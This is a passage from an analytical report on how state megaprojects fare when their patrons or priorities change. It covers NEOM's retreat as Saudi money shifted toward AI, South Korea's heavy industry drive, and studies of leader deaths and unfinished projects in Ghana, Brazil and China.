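|---|---|---|
| The Line | No new money until after 2030; redesign under way | Starved; original design all but cancelled |
| Trojena ski resort | Games lost, main contracts ended, no new money until after 2030 | Starved |
| Red Sea coastal resorts | No new money until after 2030 | Starved |
| Sindalah yacht resort | Closed after its launch | Starved |
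| World Cup stadium | Shelved indefinitely | Starved |
| Oxagon port and industrial town | Still expanding | Continued |
| Green hydrogen plant | Nearly finished | Continued |

The Line comes closest to failing the test. Someone briefed on the plans told the Financial Times that it would become "a totally different concept", according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi megacity Neom to be 'far smaller' than first envisaged, says report*. If so, resuming the 2022 version would take a new decision, and the governor's word "postponed" would be accurate only for the name. The word is fair for most of the other parts, though an official would also say it of a project that will never restart, as Tanzanian ministers did of the port at Bagamoyo.

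NEOM as a whole counts as redirected. It was planned as a home for millions of people, but the remaining staff are mostly building for freight and factories.

### Where the money went

On the day of Al-Rumayyan's speech, PIF (2026) published its strategy for 2026–30, which the crown prince's board had approved. It divides the fund's investments into three portfolios. The Financial Portfolio seeks returns in global markets, and the Strategic Portfolio manages large companies that PIF wants to turn into international champions. The Vision Portfolio develops the Saudi economy through six "ecosystems". Five are broad sectors, such as tourism or industry and logistics, and the sixth is NEOM.

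MEED (2026) read NEOM's place on the list as backing from the fund, but said the project would now have to attract private investors. That seems right. AI has no ecosystem of its own, so a forecaster who read only the strategy might conclude that NEOM still ranked above AI.

Most of the 40 billion riyals budgeted for new work at NEOM, however, is for Oxagon and utilities. Martin had reported in May that Oxagon would get about $3 billion, so either utilities account for much of the rest or his sources were counting differently. After the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the port became an important route for goods entering the Gulf, and in April NEOM was advertising a lorry and ferry route from Europe through Egypt. In October, MEED's *Neom's industrial pivot gathers pace* (2026) still described Oxagon as central to NEOM's direction.

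NEOM also wants data centres there, because seawater can cool them. It has signed a $5 billion deal for Oxagon with DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, according to Domus' *Is Saudi Arabia's The Line megaproject coming to a halt?*. Much of the plan relies on outside investment, since NEOM intends to supply power, water and data links and hopes that AI firms will build the data centres. The state itself is investing in AI mainly through HUMAIN, a PIF company that buys chips and builds data centres elsewhere in the kingdom.

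### Why the priority moved

NEOM's retreat began before the war, which started on 28 February 2026. By then planners had cut The Line to 2.4 kilometres, NEOM had cancelled the tunnels and Saudi Arabia had given up the Winter Games. Eversendai blamed "the current geopolitical situation" for losing its contract, according to Dezeen, but a contractor has reason to prefer that explanation to a client's change of mind. The war probably helped to determine which parts of the project survived, because it gave the port a use.

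A shortage of money is a better explanation. Oil prices had been low for years, foreign investment had missed its targets, and the kingdom had become a net borrower. A Saudi official told The Times, "We are now running deficits. We need to reprioritise." But the government had run a deficit in nearly every year of the decade, including some in which it was signing NEOM's largest contracts, so deficits alone don't explain the timing.

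PIF wasn't broke either. Its profit more than doubled to $17 billion in 2025 and its assets passed $900 billion, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Much of that wealth is in shareholdings it can't quickly spend, such as its 16 percent of Aramco. Its returns also look weaker than its profit. In April it reported an average annual return of over 7 percent since 2017, and in August it reported 5.8 percent. If the first figure runs to the end of 2024 and the second to the end of 2025, PIF lost money on its investments overall in 2025.

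Several of the patron's other projects shrank along with NEOM, which suggests that money was short. PIF stopped funding the LIV Golf tour after spending $5 billion, sold its 70 percent of the football club Al-Hilal, and suspended a giant cube-shaped building in Riyadh. But in September 2025 it also backed a $55 billion buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts, and spending on AI and defence was rising, so the patron still had some choice about what to give up.

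Engineering problems help explain why Mohammed bin Salman gave up The Line. The designs included a stadium 350 metres up and, below it, a building hanging over the entrance to a port. heise online reports that architects warned the hanging building could swing in the wind and eventually fall, but the people in charge ignored them. Vehicles would have had to carry away the sewage. One senior construction manager called the project "uninvestible", which suggests that the lack of foreign investors was partly due to the design.

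The crown prince may have learned this late. A planner told the Financial Times that he insisted on a height of 500 metres although advisers thought 100 metres more feasible, and that people at design exhibitions repeated whatever he said. In 2024 NEOM's board received a 100-page audit that found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of the finances by managers. heise online's *Neom management allegedly covered up high costs*, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that managers hid the real costs from him. NEOM disputes the newspaper's reading. Blattman and his colleagues would expect such concealment under personalist rule.

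In Moscow in 1953 and Riyadh in 1975, honest advice came when a new ruler took over. At NEOM, it seems to have come with the audit and a new chief executive, who could criticise his predecessor's work without criticising the chairman. The collapse in contracts followed within about a year, and that timing fits this explanation better than one based on the deficits or the war.

The hardest thing to establish is when the crown prince's enthusiasm changed. In September 2025 he told the Shura Council, an appointed advisory assembly, that he would "cancel or radically change" programmes where necessary. By January 2026 he reportedly wanted something "far smaller". But former employees told the Financial Times that he had kept dismissing worries about cost, and one described the task as "letting MBS down gently". It looks as if tighter money forced a choice and the audit made The Line the obvious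 thing to drop. If he had simply lost interest, he would have had less reason to keep NEOM's name in the strategy.

NEOM fits the organisational view poorly. It had its own company, a vast budget and the ruler as its chairman, but this protection seems mainly to have let managers hide their costs, much as Samarec's freedom from the ministries let it waste money before Fahd dissolved it in 1993. Except at the port, nobody outside the project wanted its product.

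### What AI gained, and how it could lose

Saudi Arabia's free hand in economic policy, which let Fahd protect SABIC, also let the crown prince drop The Line without a vote. Other governments might have spent years arguing over such a retreat. Almost nobody lived at The Line, and the contractors could ask only for compensation. The finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, had said in 2025 that the government would defer or cancel an announced project "without blinking". Shihabi (2026), in *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, praises this readiness to change course, writing that it "is not a weakness".

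For NEOM's creditors or a Saudi taxpayer he may well be right. For someone forecasting Saudi compute it is a reason for caution. AI was one of the main gainers when the priority moved, and a forecast made in 2022 from the kingdom's stated plans would have overestimated spending on The Line and underestimated spending on data centres. But in 2026 AI is the project the crown prince shows to foreign investors, as NEOM was in 2017. Just over three years passed between the designs for The Line and the first reports of a halt, and plans for data centres in the 2030s need his support for much longer than that.

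Official priority may not protect a project either. In April Al-Rumayyan attributed NEOM's delays to the need to prepare for the World Cup and Expo 2030, a world's fair in Riyadh. By October the government was preparing to drop five of the 15 World Cup stadiums (Martin, 2026, *Saudi set to drop plans for five 2034 World Cup stadiums*). Days earlier the finance ministry had forecast a wider deficit and a 3.6 percent fall in GDP. When cuts reach the projects that earlier cuts were meant to protect, the patron is short of money, whatever his priorities. Kern (2026), in *Wie Saudi-Arabiens Megaprojekte zur Billionenfalle wurden*, a Swiss analysis from November, also blames dependence on oil, bad incentives and a lack of investors. HUMAIN relies on the same fund and so, indirectly, on oil.

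Planners cut NEOM's 2030 target about two years before the reported halt, and contract awards collapsed in the year of the halt. Officials acknowledged a postponement only seven months after the halt. A forecaster who wants early warning of similar trouble with data centres could watch for cuts to the gigawatts due by a fixed date and a fall in orders for chips and transformers.

In a statement filed in the United States in September, PIF (2026) lists AI first among the global themes for its international investments. Some of the Saudi money that moved from NEOM to AI may therefore pay for data centres in other countries. Those would add to the kingdom's compute share only if Saudi companies control them.

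## What remains after support ends: South Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979 left much more behind than the unfinished Line, which is of almost no use to anyone but its patron. President Park Chung Hee died in October 1979, and over the next few years his successors withdrew most of the drive's special loans and tax breaks. But the steelworks, shipyards and machinery plants kept the lead they had gained over the rest of South Korean manufacturing.

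Whether the drive survived therefore depends on whether one counts the programme or the capacity it built. A programme is a set of decisions about loans, taxes and budgets, with an office to enforce them. Its capacity is the factories, firms and skills that those decisions paid for. Either can outlast the other. In South Korea the programme ended and the capacity lasted, whereas Venezuela's state oil company outlived Hugo Chávez while its output collapsed.

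### Park's motive and his tools

In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung Hee at his official residence. The next year President Nixon told America's Asian allies to rely more on their own defences, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea. Kim and Sorensen (2011), in *Reassessing the Park Chung Hee Era, 1961-1979*, trace the heavy industry drive to these events. Park wanted to arm 2.5 million reservists with Korean weapons, but the country had no arms industry. He ordered the construction of plants for cast iron, steel, heavy machinery and ships, and his planners then tried for more than fifteen months to borrow the money abroad, without success.

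In November 1971 O Wonchol, a commerce ministry official, suggested another way to make weapons. Any weapon can be divided into parts that ordinary companies can make if they keep to strict specifications. A country with good civilian steel, machinery and electronics firms would therefore already have most of an arms industry. The next day Park gave O an office in the presidential residence, where the two of them ran the drive with the chief of staff, Kim Chongnyom. Park made himself a dictator in October 1972, shortly before he announced the drive.

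The plan covered steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, and called for about $9.8 billion of investment by 1981. That was close to South Korea's entire national income in 1972, when income per head was $319. Foreign lenders had doubted that such industries could be profitable. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that it would do better to import steel and make other things.

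The economist Nathan Lane has studied the drive most closely. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, describes three main tools:

- **Directed loans.** Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit. Their interest rates averaged five percentage points below ordinary ones, which would save a firm that borrowed 10 billion won about 500 million won a year.
- **Tax relief.** Firms in key industries could choose a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit worth 8 percent of their spending on machinery, or faster write-offs for new equipment.
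- **Import policy.** The government waived up to 100 percent of the duty on imported inputs. It did not give heavy industry higher tariffs against foreign competitors than it gave other industries.

The state also trained the workers. *Mars and Manna* (Kwon, 2018) describes technical high schools that offered scholarships and cheap lodging, and whose graduates could work in defence plants instead of serving in the army. Companies that met export and quality targets got cheap loans to expand, and those that fell short risked losing their privileges. The government treated any strike in a weapons factory as a threat to national security.

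### How the drive ended

On 26 October 1979 Kim Chaegyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot Park dead. Lane dates the end of the drive to the assassination and writes that it prompted the government to withdraw the policy. A good argument for this is that a few men had run the drive from one office, and none of them was still there at the end of 1979. The chief of staff had left in December 1978, and O's service ended in 1979. Kwon adds that Park had made the system depend on him, and that later presidents could not run it.

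But Park's own government had begun to cut back the drive six months earlier. From early 1978, officials at the Economic Planning Board and economists at the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, tried to persuade him that the economy was overheating. Their efforts led to a stabilisation programme, announced in April 1979, that proposed smaller export subsidies, less investment in heavy industry, and freer prices and interest rates. According to K-Developedia's *Macroeconomic stabilization*, an extract from a KDI history, other ministries fiercely opposed the programme and Park himself ordered the export subsidies to continue. A presentation from Development Asia (2019) adds that he stayed sceptical until he saw the problems for himself, and that the government fully implemented the programme only after power changed hands in 1981.

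So Park's attention had shifted only partly to inflation. According to Kwon's chronology, the government also revised its military procurement law in the same month as the stabilisation programme, to give more support to weapons research. Park seems to have accepted fewer factories without giving up his reason for wanting them.

The next ruler, General Chun Doo-hwan, adopted the slogan of stability and growth led by private firms. His government ended the special interest rates on policy loans, and tax reforms closed the gap between favoured and other industries. New lending to heavy industry by the Korea Development Bank, the main state lender, fell after 1979. Country Studies' *South Korea Chun Economic Performance* reports that investment moved towards light industries making consumer goods.

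Chun's government still intervened to keep the companies from failing. K-Developedia's *Industrial rationalization* describes two rounds of reorganisation, in August and October 1980, covering seven industries that included cars, power generators, diesel engines and copper smelting. Following a plan from Park's last year, officials merged firms where they thought there were too many, cut spare capacity, cancelled new investment and sometimes guaranteed the remaining firm a monopoly. Later in the 1980s the state gave tax relief and financial support to other troubled industries, and the large family-owned conglomerates, or chaebol, took over many of the weaker companies.

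KDI's history calls these rescues questionable and says they strengthened the chaebol. KDI's economists had campaigned against the drive, so their judgment of it isn't neutral, but the dates and industries are on record.

By this report's definitions, Park's successors cancelled the programme in stages. Other companies absorbed some of the factories, and many more continued under the same owners.

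### Lane's comparison

Lane studied whether the drive made the targeted industries larger and more productive than they would otherwise have been. He assembled two sets of yearly figures from South Korea's surveys of manufacturers, one covering 278 narrowly defined industries from 1970 to 1986 and the other covering 88 broader ones from 1967 to 1986. He counted an industry as targeted if the drive's main laws named it.

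The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If a targeted industry's output rises from 100 in 1972 to 400 in 1980, while output in other industries rises from 100 to 200, the method estimates that the targeted industry would have reached 200 without the drive. The estimated effect of the drive is therefore a gain of 100 percent. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the drive. Lane checked the years before 1973 and found that their output had moved together. He also adjusted for differences in wages, plant size, material costs and productivity before the drive.

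The table shows Lane's preferred estimates of the average difference between targeted and other industries after 1972. Where Lane gives only the coefficient for the broader data, the percentage is calculated with his conversion formula.

| Outcome | Narrow industries | Broad industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% (not statistically significant) |
| Value added per worker | +17% | +17% |
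| Prices | −10% | −11% |
| Investment | +81% | +25% (not statistically significant) |

The estimates for output and employment depend heavily on how finely the industries are divided, so 128 percent is best read as "probably about double." The estimates for productivity and prices hardly change between the two datasets. Relative prices fell, which matters because a protected industry that wasted its subsidies would probably have charged its customers more.

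The targeted industries also became stronger exporters. Before 1973, their share of Korean exports was only 0.4 times the same goods' share of world trade. Afterwards, their chance of reaching a ratio above one, the usual sign of comparative advantage, rose by about 11 percentage points relative to other Korean industries. Heavy industry might have grown in any country at South Korea's stage of development, so Lane also compared South Korea with countries at similar income levels, and found that its heavy industries were still 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage.

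The drive also seems to have helped companies that bought from the targeted industries. Among industries outside the drive, each extra percentage point of inputs from targeted industries was associated with about 4.4 percent more value added and 0.5 percent lower prices. The price result is less certain because those industries' relative prices had begun to fall before 1973. The industries that sold to heavy industry gained little or nothing. Lane had reported in VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), an early summary of the research, that they shrank because heavy industry could import its supplies duty-free, but the 2025 study finds no clear effect on their output.

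These spillovers complicate the main comparison. The gap between the two groups understates the drive's effect if cheap Korean steel helped other industries grow, and overstates it if heavy industry took capital that other firms would have used. Lane found that investment rose in both groups, but we can't tell from this how much the other industries would have invested if half the country's credit had not gone through policy loans.

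### What the ending can test

The end of the drive offers a second test, because if cheap loans were all that sustained heavy industry's lead, the lead should have shrunk once they stopped. Lane's year-by-year estimates show that the lead in output levelled off after 1979 but lasted until 1986, when the data end. The lead in exports kept growing, and the industries that bought heavy goods had their strongest export advantage in the 1980s. Heavy products made up more than half of manufacturing exports by 1983, although Park had wanted them to reach half of all exports by 1980.

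Lane also compared individual plants between 1980 and 1986. Those in targeted industries produced up to 6 percent more from the same labour and capital than plants in other industries. The difference was clear on three of his five measures and almost absent on the other two. It seems to have grown slowly over those years, but the plant records begin only after the drive, so they can't show whether these plants were ahead before it.

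An official who judged the drive in 1980 would probably have called it a failure. Heavy industry had a lot of idle capacity, exports had shrunk in 1979 for the first time since the early 1960s, and the economy contracted in 1980. According to lecture notes from Korea University, heavy industry recovered after 1983. A successor who closed the factories in 1980 because they were losing money would have destroyed capacity that was in demand a few years later.

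That heavy industry kept its lead is good evidence that the factories could manage without Park's particular package of subsidies, but weaker evidence that they could manage without the state. Directed credit continued, and according to K-Developedia, central bank lending to commercial banks rose from about the size of the banking system's reserves in 1981 to twice their size in 1985. Some troubled industries also got rescue money, and Lane's data can't separate the effects of lasting skill from those of continuing help.

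Lane's estimates also cannot measure the effect of Park's death. Every targeted industry lost its patron on the same day, so there is no group of heavy industries that kept theirs to compare against. Park also died in the same year as the stabilisation programme and the second oil shock, when oil prices rose steeply. A shock that hit all industries equally would not affect the comparison, but expensive oil must have hurt petrochemicals more than, say, clothing. Lane's main estimates avoid this problem because they depend on the start of the drive. Nixon's change of policy prompted that start, and it had nothing to do with the prospects of Korean steel.

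Debt might have forced Park to make the same cuts had he lived. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* reports that foreign loans paid for most of the drive, but that foreign debt was about the same share of national income in 1979 as in 1973. The burden grew in 1980, when output fell and the government devalued the won, which had been fixed at 484 to the dollar for five years, so each dollar of debt cost more won to repay. Inflation was above 20 percent in 1981. Park would have had to cut something, and he had already agreed to the outline of the cuts.

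Park's death probably decided how far the cuts went and how soon. He had resisted parts of the programme, and according to K-Developedia his government kept to piecemeal measures. Soviet officials had waited for Stalin to die in 1953 before pressing their objections, but Korean reformers had spent a year pressing theirs on Park and had partly persuaded him, so his resistance was already weakening when he died.

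Chun also had little reason to punish the companies. He was a general, as Park had been, and heavy industry was not a rival's stronghold. South Korea is therefore a mild test of whether projects survive a change of ruler, closer to Malaysia in 2003 than to the election that ended Sierra Leone's airport project. The factories were already built when Chun took over, so even a ruler who thought the drive a mistake should have kept open those that could cover their running costs. Lane does not count what the drive cost the country, so the factories' survival doesn't show whether Park was right to build them.

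### Why the capacity lasted

Most of the surviving companies had customers outside Park's government. Hyundai built its shipyard at Ulsan in 1974, and by February 1976 South Korean yards had contracts for 141 ships, according to Kwon. Shipowners' demand for these ships did not depend on who was president. The yard's owner, now called HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, still builds ships and engines more than fifty years after the drive began.

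Skills stayed too, because workers could use them elsewhere. Kwon writes that when Kia learned to weld armoured vehicle hulls in 1976, the technique spread to car plants and shipyards. Lane finds that costs fell as an industry's accumulated output grew, and fell faster in the targeted industries. Plants also did better when the rest of their industry had more experience, which suggests that knowledge moved between companies. Lane presents this as a correlation, since more efficient plants also tend to produce more.

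The equipment was also long-lived. A shipyard that opened in 1974 and ran for thirty years would do five-sixths of its work after 1979, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years. The steel company POSCO began production in 1973, and the governments after Park's kept it state-owned until about 2000. By then its assets were worth many times its original cost, though not after adjusting for inflation.

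Customers seem to have mattered most, because the arms industry, which Park cared about most, did worse than the rest of the drive. It shared many companies, engineers and machines with the civilian factories, but its main buyer was the South Korean state. When Chun reduced support, the companies' weapons work deteriorated, and he turned to American technology. Kim Dae-jung's government passed a law to encourage joint civilian and military development only in 1998. Kwon finds a similar difference among the conglomerates. Kia and Daewoo, which had grown quickly on state contracts, were very vulnerable when later governments scaled heavy industry back, while Samsung and LG depended less on defence work and were freer to choose their own products.

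## What studies of many leaders and many projects show

Sierra Leone's airport, Stalin's desert canal and NEOM are famous partly because something dramatic happened to them. Few people write about a project that lost its patron and carried on, or one that kept its patron and slowly ran out of money. Famous cases can therefore make patrons look more important than they are, even if every account is accurate.

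### How famous cases mislead

Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects lose their patron. In both groups 30 percent stop before completion, so losing a patron makes no difference. Now suppose historians and journalists cover every project that stopped after its patron fell, because that makes a good story, but only a tenth of the other stopped projects and a twentieth of the finished ones.

| Projects | Stopped | Finished | Share that stopped |
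|---|---|---|---|
| Lost patron, all | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Lost patron, written about | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| Kept patron, all | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| Kept patron, written about | 24 | 28 | 46% |

A careful reader of all 119 accounts would conclude that a project is about twice as likely to stop if it loses its patron. Reading more accounts wouldn't correct this, because writers would still choose which projects to cover in the same way. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing projects before they know how any of them ended, or by choosing which changes of ruler to study without looking at what followed.

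Even a complete list would not show whether a project stopped because its patron fell, since one crisis can cause both, as happened with Suharto. To separate the two causes, economists look for rulers who left office for reasons unrelated to the economy.

### Rulers who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassin may be reacting to events in the country. That left 65 deaths from natural causes, most often heart disease, and 12 from accidents. They could use only 57 of these 77 deaths because growth figures were missing for some countries and a few deaths came too soon after another.

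The timing of a heart attack doesn't depend on the economy, so the year in which such a ruler dies is close to random. The deaths therefore form a natural experiment, in which chance sorts the cases almost as a lottery would, without a researcher arranging it. Jones and Olken checked that growth in the preceding years did not predict the deaths. They also repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier and found no unusual change in growth, as they should if the method is sound. Their rule excludes many of the best-known successions, because assassins killed Park and Faisal, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and Suharto resigned.

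Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with average growth in the five years after it. On average, growth changed by only 0.1 percentage points a year. Leaders could still matter, because growth should rise when a bad ruler dies and fall when a good one does, and these changes would offset each other in the average. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction.

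Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of about 6 percentage points, or a variance of 36. Luck alone would give the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2 × 36 / 5, or 14.4. The variance around the deaths was 31 percent higher, about 18.9. The change of leader accounts for the extra 4.5, and each of the two leaders contributes half, or 2.25. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth. After ten years, that would make a country about 16 percent richer than it would be under an average leader. This assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the rulers they replace, each leader's effect must be larger than 1.5 points to produce the same change.

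Jones and Olken found an effect of about 2.1 points among autocrats and detected none among democratic leaders. They found the strongest effect among autocrats who ruled without parties or a legislature, and no effect where autocrats governed alongside political parties. These findings give some support to both the patron view and the organisational view. A ruler's death can change a great deal, but mainly in countries where no party or assembly can keep the successor on the old course.

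Changes in economic growth are only indirect evidence of what happens to individual projects, though. Jones and Olken also studied government policy after leaders' deaths. Inflation changed markedly when autocrats died, but the evidence on fiscal policy, the closest measure they had to project budgets, was ambiguous at best. A new ruler may keep total spending the same but change what it buys, as Moi did with Kenya's roads.

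We can also learn little about any one ruler from this result. By the arithmetic above, the difference between two five-year averages has a standard deviation of 3.8 points in ordinary times and about 4.3 around a leader's death, so the change around a single death rarely stands out. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's contribution separately, found few they could distinguish from chance, and concluded that it is difficult to know who is good for growth. Someone who expects an autocrat to die soon should therefore allow for a wider range of outcomes, both better and worse, instead of predicting decline.

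### Personalist rule, growth and foreign owners

Blattman and colleagues compared economic growth in countries by how much power one person holds. From 1961 to 2010, average growth was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies, where a party, army or other body limits the leader, and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. An extra point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

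Badly run countries may be more likely to end up with personalist rulers, so these averages alone don't show that personalism slows growth. Blattman and colleagues therefore followed each country as its regime changed, and adjusted for its income over the previous four years, because regimes often change during slumps. They repeated this with seven pairings of a measure of autocracy and a measure of personalism. Income was significantly lower under a personalist autocracy than under an institutionalised one in only three of the seven, by about 1 percent in the first year. The measures often classify the same ruler differently, and Mao counts as personalist on some but not others. If autocracy slows growth at all, it seems to do so in personalist regimes.

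Using the measure that most clearly showed slower growth, they found that personalist autocracies had about 4 percent less private investment in the short run than other autocracies, but no less public investment. Such rulers seem to keep building with state money while private investors hold back, as they did from The Line. With another measure, they found worse schooling and higher child mortality instead, so it is unclear why personalist autocracies grew more slowly.

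Foreign partners, who helped to keep SABIC disciplined, have a particular reason to watch a personalist ruler's health. Liptrot's *Personalist Property* (2023) covers 86 cases between 1950 and 2010 in which an autocrat died, retired because of ill health, or lost power while terminally ill. The last group matters because supporters often desert a dying ruler, and historians then record the fall as a revolution or a coup. The Shah of Iran and Mobutu fled while ill and soon died in exile.

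On average, governments were no more likely to seize a major foreign investment after these departures than at other times, with a chance of about 6 percent a year in both cases. The chance rose only if the departing ruler had been personalist, by 11 to 16 percentage points for each extra standard deviation of personalism.

In Azerbaijan, for example, President Heydar Aliyev died in 2003 and his son Ilham succeeded him. In October 2005 Ilham's government jailed the economy minister, Farhad Aliyev (no relation), and Farhad's brother, who part-owned an aluminium venture with a foreign company, Fondel. According to Fondel, officials began interfering in the business that month, and the state eventually seized investments worth $57 million. This may have happened simply because Fondel had lost its protector, but the new economy minister was also less keen on private ownership.

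The evidence is thinner than the percentages make it seem. Six percent of the 170 yearly records that followed a departure is only about ten seizures, and the whole result depends on which rulers' departures came before those ten. The main result was not significant with another measure of personalism, although a simpler split between more and less personalist rulers still showed a difference in the same direction. The paper is also an unfinished draft that describes Fondel as Canadian, German and Dutch in different places. A seizure also need not end a project, since the new owner may run the plant as before.

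Most regimes outlive their rulers. According to earlier research that Liptrot cites, single-party regimes survived a leader's death in 96 percent of cases, monarchies in 95 percent and personalist regimes in 78 percent. Shah, in *Institutions as Insurance*, an unpublished paper, argues that the important thing is an established way of choosing the next ruler. Shah scored countries on this and tracked the successors of 59 leaders who died in office. In the higher-scoring half, 2 of 30 successors later lost power irregularly, for instance in a coup, compared with 13 of 29 in the lower-scoring half.

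That is a big gap, but regime type makes up half of Shah's score, and liberal democracies get full marks on that half. The comparison is therefore partly between democracies and dictatorships, and coups are rare in democracies for many reasons. Singapore scores only 0.37 out of 1, although it has changed prime ministers smoothly since 1990. Shah found that the score predicted better than a standard measure of democracy, but the data for that test were available for only 27 of the deaths. The figures are tentative, and they cover the survival of successors, not of projects.

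### Why a third of Ghana's projects stay unfinished

Researchers can study far more building projects than presidents' deaths if they accept small projects. For *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Williams (2016) collected the annual progress reports that Ghana's district governments wrote from 2011 to 2013. These contained 14,246 records of schools, latrines, staff houses and similar works, with some projects recorded in more than one year. About a third of the reports were missing or unusable, but districts with incomplete reporting finished projects at about the same rate as the others.

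The typical project was supposed to take five months. Fewer than half were finished within a year, and 35.5 percent were still unfinished after three. The chance of completion fell with each year, and Williams estimates that 33.5 percent of projects will never be finished. Abandoned projects had used just over half their budgets on average, and together they consumed 18.6 percent of the districts' capital spending, enough to build 667 small schools a year. The version published in 2017 gives the share never finished as a third and the share of spending as nearly a fifth.

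Theft does not seem to explain why these projects went unfinished. If it did, districts would have paid contractors for work they had not done. Williams found that on unfinished projects, underpayments of at least 10 percent were more than three times as common as overpayments of that size. Corruption may still raise prices or lower quality, but a contractor who is overcharging has good reason to finish the job and collect.

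Robinson and Torvik's reasoning about white elephants suggests another explanation. A politician might leave a school half built before an election so that parents have to re-elect him to get it finished. Ghana voted in December 2012, but districts finished about the same share of projects that year as in 2011 and 2013, and the central government finished a slightly larger share of its own. This counts against deliberate delay in Ghana but doesn't refute their model, which concerns projects that only one party is willing to run. Either party would presumably want a school.

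Williams blames bargaining among local politicians. Each member of a district assembly wants something built in his own area, so he votes for a colleague's school in return for later support for his own latrine. Once he has the latrine, he has little reason to keep paying for the school. The district spends its money on new projects and misses a payment on an old one, and the contractor stops work. Stalin's camp ministry had a similar problem on a far larger scale, since it kept starting projects that it didn't have the budget to finish.

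The best evidence for this comes from comparing two grants that the same local politicians and officials spent. One came from the central government and the other mostly from foreign donors, who required districts to budget for finishing old projects before starting new ones. After three years, districts had finished 78.5 percent of the donor-funded projects and 64 percent of the government-funded ones. After adjusting for project type and district, Williams found a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap was about 17 points in districts that mostly voted for the opposition, where the president's appointees had least reason to maintain a bargain, and it disappeared where nearly everyone voted for the ruling party. Central control did not ensure completion. A national education fund that paid contractors directly had the lowest completion rate, 44.8 percent.

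The same party governed Ghana throughout, yet about a third of the projects failed. President John Atta Mills died in July 2012, but his vice-president took over, the elected members of the assemblies stayed in place, and completion rates that year were similar to those in the years before and after. Anyone studying patrons therefore needs a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group of cases. If a third of projects fail under stable leadership, a project that fails after its patron loses power might well have failed anyway.

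### Stopped works in Brazil

Brazil's records also show many stalled projects. *Obras federais paralisadas de creches e escolas* (Coelho 2021), a report for the watchdog Transparência Brasil, covers 15,211 schools and crèches that the federal government had helped fund by December 2020. Half were finished and 16 percent were under way. Officials had cancelled 17 percent, some of which may never have started. Another 10 percent were unfinished after their funding agreements lapsed, and 3 percent had stopped with the agreement still in force.

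Coelho found 771 works that had stopped and later finished, most of them within two and a half years of first stopping. Works that were further along when they stopped were more likely to finish, as sunk-cost reasoning would predict. But in Coelho's statistical model, only 68 of 2,747 stopped works had a better than 60 percent chance of finishing in the next three and a half years.

Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, examined 38,412 contracts for public works of all kinds and found that at least 14,403, or 37 percent, had halted. These made up only about 20 percent of the total value, so they were smaller on average than the others. Governments may protect large works better, or small ones may stay on the books for years after being abandoned. The court named technical failings and interruptions in funding among the main causes of the halts.

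All such counts depend on what officials choose to record. Ferreira's more recent survey for Brazil's municipalities, *Levantamento de obras paralisadas após o pacto de retomada*, counted 4,849 halted works. It could not measure halted housing projects precisely because the ministry's database no longer had a category for halted projects.

### New mayors and city chiefs

Chinese cities typically change leaders every three to five years, so researchers can use them to study whether a change of leader stops projects. Shen, Wu and Wu (2022), in *City‐chief turnover and place‐based policy change*, tracked where city governments released land for industry between 2007 and 2017, which shows which areas each leader favoured. A new chief typically dropped some of the predecessor's policies immediately and started new ones about a year later. Chiefs with stronger hopes of promotion changed policy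 more, and the disruption hurt local development.

This is fairly good evidence that successors cancel projects early because they would get no credit for finishing someone else's work. It also makes Beria's sixteen days look less unusual. But Shen and colleagues measured land, and a city can stop releasing land in a district without abandoning the factories already there. The party also decides when to move a leader, and may promote the successful ones first, so these changes of leader are less random than deaths from heart disease.

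*Political cycles of infrastructure investment*, a study of 2,399 leaders in 283 Chinese cities from 2002 to 2016, found that infrastructure investment grew faster, on average, in cities that changed leaders more often. Investment can rise even when projects are abandoned, for example when a new leader leaves an industrial zone half-built and unproductive and starts a bigger one. Eaton and Kostka (2014), in *Authoritarian environmentalism undermined?*, suggest from fieldwork in China that moving officials frequently may hold back slow work such as shifting a city away from energy-hungry industry.

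Some programmes do last. *Temporary leaders and stable institutions* attributes the survival of certain low-carbon experiments to mid-level bureaucrats, who hold permanent posts while their superiors change. Aramco's Saudi managers protected their company in a similar way.

Newspaper reports are less useful here, because reporters notice the dramatic cases. *Leadership shake-ups raise fears of a stall in Shanxi city's drive*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes worries about the rebuilding of old Datong after its leader, Geng, moved to another city in 2013. It adds that many projects in China stay unfinished after such transfers. But the rebuilding was due to finish by the end of 2012, so it was already late when Geng left.

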